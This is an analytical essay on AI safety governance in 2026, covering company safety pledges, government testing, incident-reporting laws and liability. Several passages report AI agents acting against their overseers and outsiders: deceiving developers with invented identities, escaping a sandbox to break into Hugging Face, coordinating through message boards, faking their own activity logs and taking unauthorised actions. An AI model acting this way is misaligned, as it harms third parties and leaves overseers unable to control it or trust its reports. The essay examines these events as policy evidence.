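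Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some reviewed by outsiders, and an appendix lists commitments that depend on what its competitors do. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This replaced a fixed trigger with the judgement of leaders whose company would lose out by stopping. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

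Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost adds "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

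Whether a lone pause makes the world safer depends on two quantities. Call the risk from Anthropic's own development *r*, and the extra risk from its rivals if it stops *d*. Pausing helps only if

*r* > *d*

Anthropic argues that *d* is large, because customers and researchers would move to companies with weaker protections. Its critics think that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies hurry. If they are right, rivals would slow down a little if Anthropic paused, so *d* would be negative and the pause would help even if Anthropic's own models were quite safe. Nobody has measured either quantity. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because billions of dollars depended on its answer.

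As far as outsiders know, no model had triggered the pause when Anthropic removed it, so in a narrow sense the company never broke its promise. But a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping becomes expensive, and Anthropic dropped this one before then. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers still considered it a broken commitment and asked why any other company should make one if Anthropic couldn't.

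### OpenAI shelves a finished model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One examined whether the model stayed within the task it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported honestly what it had done.

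The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 had drawbacks for OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision and for earlier pauses in developing other models. He responds to the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt by arguing that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

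This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercial release even when rivals are close behind, but the sacrifice was fairly small. OpenAI gave up one version in a series, kept the underlying model for later versions, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By contrast, Anthropic's old promise could have required it to stop developing stronger models until its safeguards caught up.

Comparing a model with its predecessor also sets a low standard if the predecessor is unsafe. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model had invented identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked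 targets it had described as real.

A company's standards also depend on whether its managers listen to the staff who apply them. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Jackson concludes that no private company should be making this decision, however well OpenAI made it this time, because Google, Meta and xAI have strong reasons to decide differently.

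### A public accusation and a six-week delay

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published the MisAnthropic Statement. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel and Turing prize winners, had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

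The signers didn't agree on a policy. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists among them Beff Jezos, the pen name of a leading advocate of faster AI development. People who want AI to slow down and people who find safety talk hypocritical could agree that Anthropic's words and conduct didn't match. So the number of signatures is better evidence of the company's reputation than of what it should do instead. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues more specifically that a company that justifies building dangerous technology by claiming to race more safely than others must also do everything it can to end the race.

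Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said it needed the time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it follows its developers' intentions and human values. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was too slow. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were following.

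News reports disagree about what Anthropic put on hold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Delaying pretraining postpones a model's internal use as well as its release, whereas a company that only holds back a release can still use the model internally, including to develop the next one.

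Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger models. He wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of what he recommends for every company. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition affects a company that says it wants to go slower.

Nine months after saying that it couldn't bind itself to pause, Anthropic delayed a model, although no rule required it to. The old promise may have been unnecessary because the company's own standards were enough. Public criticism may also have worked, though the company had begun moving staff months earlier. Or six weeks may have been short enough to do the company little harm. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but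 Anthropic had released new models that same month. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading in a new and volatile stock is weak evidence.

Neither company has yet shown that it would hold back and let rivals move ahead for as long as a serious problem might take to solve. Their competitors' behaviour matters as much, and there is less evidence about it. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could plausibly spread practices that are easy to adopt, but it is much less likely to spread a long pause, because the companies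 that don't join in gain the most.

### Voluntary testing by governments

If companies shouldn't mark their own work, government testers could do it, but the British and American testing institutes both depend on developers' consent.

| Arrangement | Who sees the model | When | Power to delay release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government testers | By agreement, before or after release | None |
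| US agreements with CAISI | Commerce Department testers | By agreement, before or after release | None |
| US order of June 2026 | Security officials, then "trusted partners" | For up to 30 days before release | None in the order itself |

AI companies were slow to give governments access to their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute anything close to such access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, now called CAISI, that August. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release testing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the American tests concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

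Testing has led companies to fix flaws in their systems. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and the company changed some of its software and retrained some of its filters. Anthropic also redesigned part of its safeguards after CAISI and the British testers found ways past them.

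These are clear changes in behaviour, and they probably made misuse harder. They are also the changes companies make most willingly, because a repair improves the product and takes little time. When the institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they got past its built-in safeguards in most attempts, and Anthropic released it on schedule. No developer is publicly known to have abandoned a release because of a voluntary government test.

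The tests can expose outsiders to the dangerous behaviour they uncover. In July 2026 the British institute gave two models access to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards to see how well they could hack. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created false identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

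The US executive order of 2 June 2026 moved much of the decision-making to the security services. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the tests behind that decision may be secret. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the cut the industry's latest victory.

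According to Nolan's sources, the unpublished framework that officials showed to AI companies in August covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Testing at that stage is more realistic but leaves little time to fix serious problems. During the review, the company's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model. If so, the framework would address the danger of internal use, which most licensing proposals do not cover.

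It apparently leaves out open-weight models. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer products the government has looked at, but the omission is more serious for safety because no one can recall open-weight models after release.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", and formally officials can't delay a release. But since the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a developer has had to consider what might happen if it refuses a request. This pressure can make voluntary testing more effective. It also removes the main advantage of a voluntary scheme, which is that companies speak freely because they have nothing to fear from the testers.

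### Does voluntary practice lead to law or delay it?

The day after OpenAI shelved its model, six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Like the commitments of 2023, it has no penalties, but it refers to future laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which suggests he saw less need than Amodei for further measures.

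Supporters of voluntary practice say that it gives lawmakers something to base laws on. In 2023 nobody knew what a good safety framework contained, so a law passed then would have been based on guesses. Companies tried out thresholds and tests, and GovAI notes that their frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Software companies similarly began by voluntarily agreeing to accept reports of security flaws in their products, and SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* describes how the practice gained force once buyers, insurers and auditors expected it.

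The opposing argument is that promises make legislators think someone is already dealing with the problem. American power companies avoided regulation of coal ash this way until a dam failed. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that a voluntary process "could look reassuring without materially reducing risk". Some companies have also opposed laws close to their own promises. By August 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all signed the Seoul commitments, yet they were objecting to a California bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety plans. They said that the bill's liability rules were too broad and that Congress should set the standard. The governor vetoed the bill, and Congress has not set one.

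The evidence is mixed on whether voluntary commitments lead to legislation. In California, New York and Europe, lawmakers had voluntary frameworks to build on within about two years. At the US federal level, more than three years of commitments have led only to more commitments, and a draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies made the same promises in all these places, so the promises can't by themselves explain why some governments legislated and others didn't.

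The companies' incentives may now be changing. Anthropic dropped its pause because rivals would not stop, and a law that also binds rivals would remove that reason. Amodei now asks for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a limit on how fast AI may be used to build stronger AI, with states free to go further in most areas. How hard Anthropic lobbies for those rules when a bill comes to a vote will show its intentions better than another version of its policy.

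## Disclosure duties and incident reporting

In 2025, Google and xAI published safety reports late, which drew criticism but broke no law. A disclosure duty makes such reports compulsory. Most of these duties don't limit what a company may build or sell, so they reduce harm only if somebody acts on the information.

Disclosure and incident reporting can work in two ways. If the law makes the information public, investors, customers and campaigners can react to it, and companies may improve their practices to avoid embarrassment. If reports are confidential, the people who run a technology can admit mistakes and near misses to a trusted office, which warns others before the same mistake causes an accident. It is hard to do both at once, because people are less frank when they expect their words to be published.

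### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress passed a law that makes American factories report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, but does not limit those releases. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, the database that King and Lenox used to test Responsible Care.

The economist James Hamilton found that the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later examined the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most and found that they went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Across all plants, reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade.

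Some of that fall was only in the reported figures. In 1998 Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller traced many of the biggest reductions in reported waste to companies reclassifying recycling as part of production, which they didn't have to report. The reporting thresholds distort the figures too. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds a year to 9,900 can drop out of the inventory, so its reported releases go to zero while its real ones hardly change. Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors, and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings.

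The real reductions also had other causes, including a much stricter Clean Air Act from 1990. Every large plant in the covered industries had to report, so there are no similar exempt plants to compare them with. Konar and Cohen's result is the best evidence that publicity mattered, because the companies they compared were subject to much the same regulations. But the companies whose share prices fell most may also have had the most pollution that was cheap to remove. Disclosure probably reduced pollution, though by much less than the headline figure.

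### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove the names and alert the FAA and the industry to hazards.

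In return, the FAA won't fine reporters or suspend their licences if they report an inadvertent violation within ten days, it involved no crime or accident, and they had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

People in aviation clearly trust NASA's aviation reporting system. They have sent it more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. A regulator that waited for airliners to crash would have only a handful of cases to learn from. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. No one has separated the system's effect on deaths from that of better aircraft and training.

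A warning also has to reach somebody who acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come close there, including 85 when they had come very close. The FAA had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

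### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was among the first places to require public disclosure about AI. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. If it passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is:

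30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

The law sets no minimum ratio. It relies on applicants and the public to react to a bad one.

Employers have published little for anyone to react to. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 of them, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer who says that a manager weighs the score along with other things can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't see how much weight the manager gives the score.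 An employer with a poor ratio also has a strong reason to decide this, since a published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

City officials did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The department had received two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

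A factory has to report its chemicals once they exceed a weight that an inspector can verify. New York's employers have to report only if they acknowledge something about a manager's thinking, which is harder to verify. Laws on frontier models also have to define what triggers the duty to report.

### California, New York and Illinois

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed that September with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law combines public disclosure with confidential reporting.

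Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's main duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model before releasing it. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. They must also send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

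The law lets the state enforce companies' voluntary frameworks but leaves the content to the companies. Developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The attorney general can sue a large developer that ignores its own framework or misleads the public about it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not have made the accusation without a published framework, but companies can defend themselves more easily when the framework is vague.

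New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that all three states define a critical safety incident in the same words.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce those risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

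A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Tech Policy Press reports that more than twenty companies have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries. The European system therefore depends more on the regulator and less on public reaction than California's does.

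| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations, large developers only | Systemic risk, presumed over 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
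| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's highest fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible. The AI Office can also demand documents and commission independent evaluations, including access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission was publicly known to have fined a developer under these rules.

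### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The first serious test came within months, when Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent had carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible.

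Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing how well they could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Then they broke in, partly with stolen credentials.

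OpenAI staff later said at a security conference in August that the agents had worked together through message boards (Fortune, 2026). Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

There were other cases. In May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German wiki in May. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems. Anthropic described four cases in which it had told its models that they were in a simulation,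 although a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

### Why California's law did not apply

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
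- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that the damage exceeds $1 billion.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to escape the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

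Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every means of solving their task. The faked logs, which became public in late August, make deception much easier to argue.

The exception for tests is also disputed. KQED reads it as covering the evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sealed environment, not to make its agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Their reading fits the wording better.

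Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. It is also an odd condition for a reporting duty, because a company must judge what the event implies about some future disaster before it knows whether it has to report, and officials would need the report to make that judgement themselves. The company also has a reason to conclude that the risk has not increased. New York City's employers are in much the same position when they decide how heavily they rely on a score.

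The law may also not cover the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it isn't publicly known whether the model passed that threshold, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. As training methods become more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models will fall below the threshold.

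Cal OES told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable. A small office has reason to avoid a flood of trivial reports, but an attack by seven hundred agents on another company is not trivial. Reporting systems can also handle large volumes, as NASA does with about 100,000 aviation reports a year.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits, and its list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But that bill, too, counted an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument. The audits might have made more difference than the reporting rule.

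### What came out anyway

The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary account than it would have from a compulsory report. As LawAI points out, a report under SB 53 can be very brief. The developer has to say when the incident happened, summarise it, explain why it counts under the law, and state whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES order a follow-up investigation. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public gets only an annual anonymised summary.

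Voluntary disclosure had its own limits. OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their report was informative about the agents but contained little about OpenAI's failures. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation that could go further.

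Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, they attract more scrutiny than companies that stay silent. When KQED reported on the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Outsiders could not tell whether these two companies' models had escaped more often or their rivals had disclosed less.

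### How Europe heard about it

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but EU law did not clearly require it to. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches. These guidelines aren't binding, but the code of practice that OpenAI signed contains similar wording.

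The duties also apply to models on the EU market, but OpenAI said that the main cause of the incident was an internal model it didn't intend to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI considers Sol the more natural trigger for the report. OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the incident if only internal models had been involved.

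OpenAI's record of reporting the other intrusions is patchy. The Commission says OpenAI has filed a report on the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack, and when LawAI examined the cases, OpenAI had not said whether it had reported the Australian breach. Outside researchers found the wiki hijacking before OpenAI or the AI Office did. A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, so LawAI wants California to require reasonable detection procedures as well.

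Lawmakers in several places have adopted disclosure duties for frontier AI, but compliance is hard to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The European duty may have prompted OpenAI to tell a regulator about the Hugging Face incident, although the company was also telling the public. There is no evidence yet that either law has prevented an intrusion.

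### Who may blow the whistle

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its disclosures, and SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for these protections and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

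The final text of SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, and probably an engineer on another team who happened to find the agents' message board. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*).

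California's general whistleblower law gives other employees some protection when they report a suspected crime or breach of regulations. It protects them less when the conduct is dangerous but legal. The state says OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack, so an employee who revealed it could not safely have claimed protection on the grounds that the company's silence was a violation.

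### Is transparency a good place to start?

Two think tanks that often disagree on regulation both defend California's approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It also credits these laws with holding developers to their safety commitments.

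The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), led by Scott Singer, agrees that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules, and calls it a "critical first step". But it puts more weight on the next steps, including fuller incident reports and more capacity to check companies' claims. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though its recommendations would increase scrutiny of both companies.

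The events of summer 2026 support the general argument for disclosure better than they support SB 53. Evidence about the intrusions changed the debate quickly, and even OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). But that evidence came from a victim, outside researchers and voluntary disclosures. If the law is meant to give officials early evidence of danger, it failed in the clearest case so far.

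California is already revising its AI safety framework. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

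LawAI's proposed amendments would spare developers the hardest judgements by requiring them to report events they can observe, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, even if no one is harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much compute they took to train. Developers would also have to report near misses, and Cal OES could demand records and testimony.

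Aviation is most useful as a guide to reporting near misses. Like NASA, Cal OES doesn't bring cases itself, but it may pass reports to the attorney general, who does. If each admission could become evidence, a developer's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. LawAI mentions aviation's protection for people who file reports as one model for Europe, and California could offer similar protection.

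The immunity would have to be narrow, though. Aviation protects individuals who make honest mistakes, whereas a frontier developer is a company that chose how to build its sandbox and whether to turn off the filters. The FAA also gives no immunity for accidents. Similarly, a developer could get protection for reporting an agent that it caught inside its own network, but not for one that had broken into someone else's.

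## Liability and insurance

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm because they expect to pay for any they cause, so officials don't have to write detailed safety rules first. It depends on the penalty, unlike aviation's reporting scheme, which gets people to admit mistakes by sparing them one.

### How the threat of damages works

Suppose that an accident would do $100 million of harm, and that a company has a 5% chance of causing one. Spending $1 million on precautions would cut the chance to 2%, and a second million would cut it to 1.5%:

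First million: (5% − 2%) × $100 million = $3 million saved

Second million: (2% − 1.5%) × $100 million = $0.5 million saved

A company that must pay for the harm will spend the first million on preventing it, but not the second. On these figures, that is also best for everyone else, because the second million would prevent less than a million's worth of harm.

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. A negligence rule requires judges to know what proper care is, which is hard when AI developers disagree about which precautions work. The rule also gives a careful company no reason to do less of a risky activity, since the company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

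### When the harm is larger than the company

Now take a company worth $10 billion with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion in expected harm

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million in expected cost to the company

If a company with $100 million in assets could cause $10 billion in harm, removing the risk would be worth up to $10 billion to society, but the company would pay at most $100 million to do it. Shavell (1986) analysed this gap formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company that can't pay the full damages acts as if they were no larger than its assets, so it takes too little care and may engage in activities it should avoid.

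Shavell found that negligence is less prone to this problem, because a company can escape liability completely by taking proper care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the reverse when precautions cost money, as most AI safety work does. A company facing bankruptcy loses little by spending money on safety, because its victims would otherwise collect that money.

Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, as large firms moved hazardous work into them. The biggest AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so they have more to lose, but a start-up with few assets can cause harm with a model it downloaded for free.

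Insurance fixes only part of the problem. A company with $30,000 that buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on other people, so poorer companies tend to buy too little. The effect on safety depends on what the insurer can check. An insurer can easily confirm that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device and lower the plant's premium. But if the insurer can't tell how well the plant trains its operators, Shavell argues, insurance weakens the owner's reason to train them.

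### What liability has done elsewhere

Workers' compensation provides some of the better evidence that liability prevents harm. American employers pay for most injuries at work regardless of fault, and large employers' premiums rise with their accident record. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that job deaths would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability, raised traffic deaths by about 6% in the US states that adopted them. They also found that deaths rose as more drivers bought insurance, which fits Shavell's warning that insurance can make people less careful.

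Lawsuits have also driven makers of useful products out of the market. In the early 1980s American parents sued the makers of whooping cough vaccine, alleging that it had caused brain damage. Later research found no good evidence that it caused lasting brain damage. By late 1984 only one of the three commercial makers was still supplying the country, and the price rose from under a dollar a dose to more than $11 in 1986. Congress responded by creating a no-fault compensation fund, funded by a tax on each dose.

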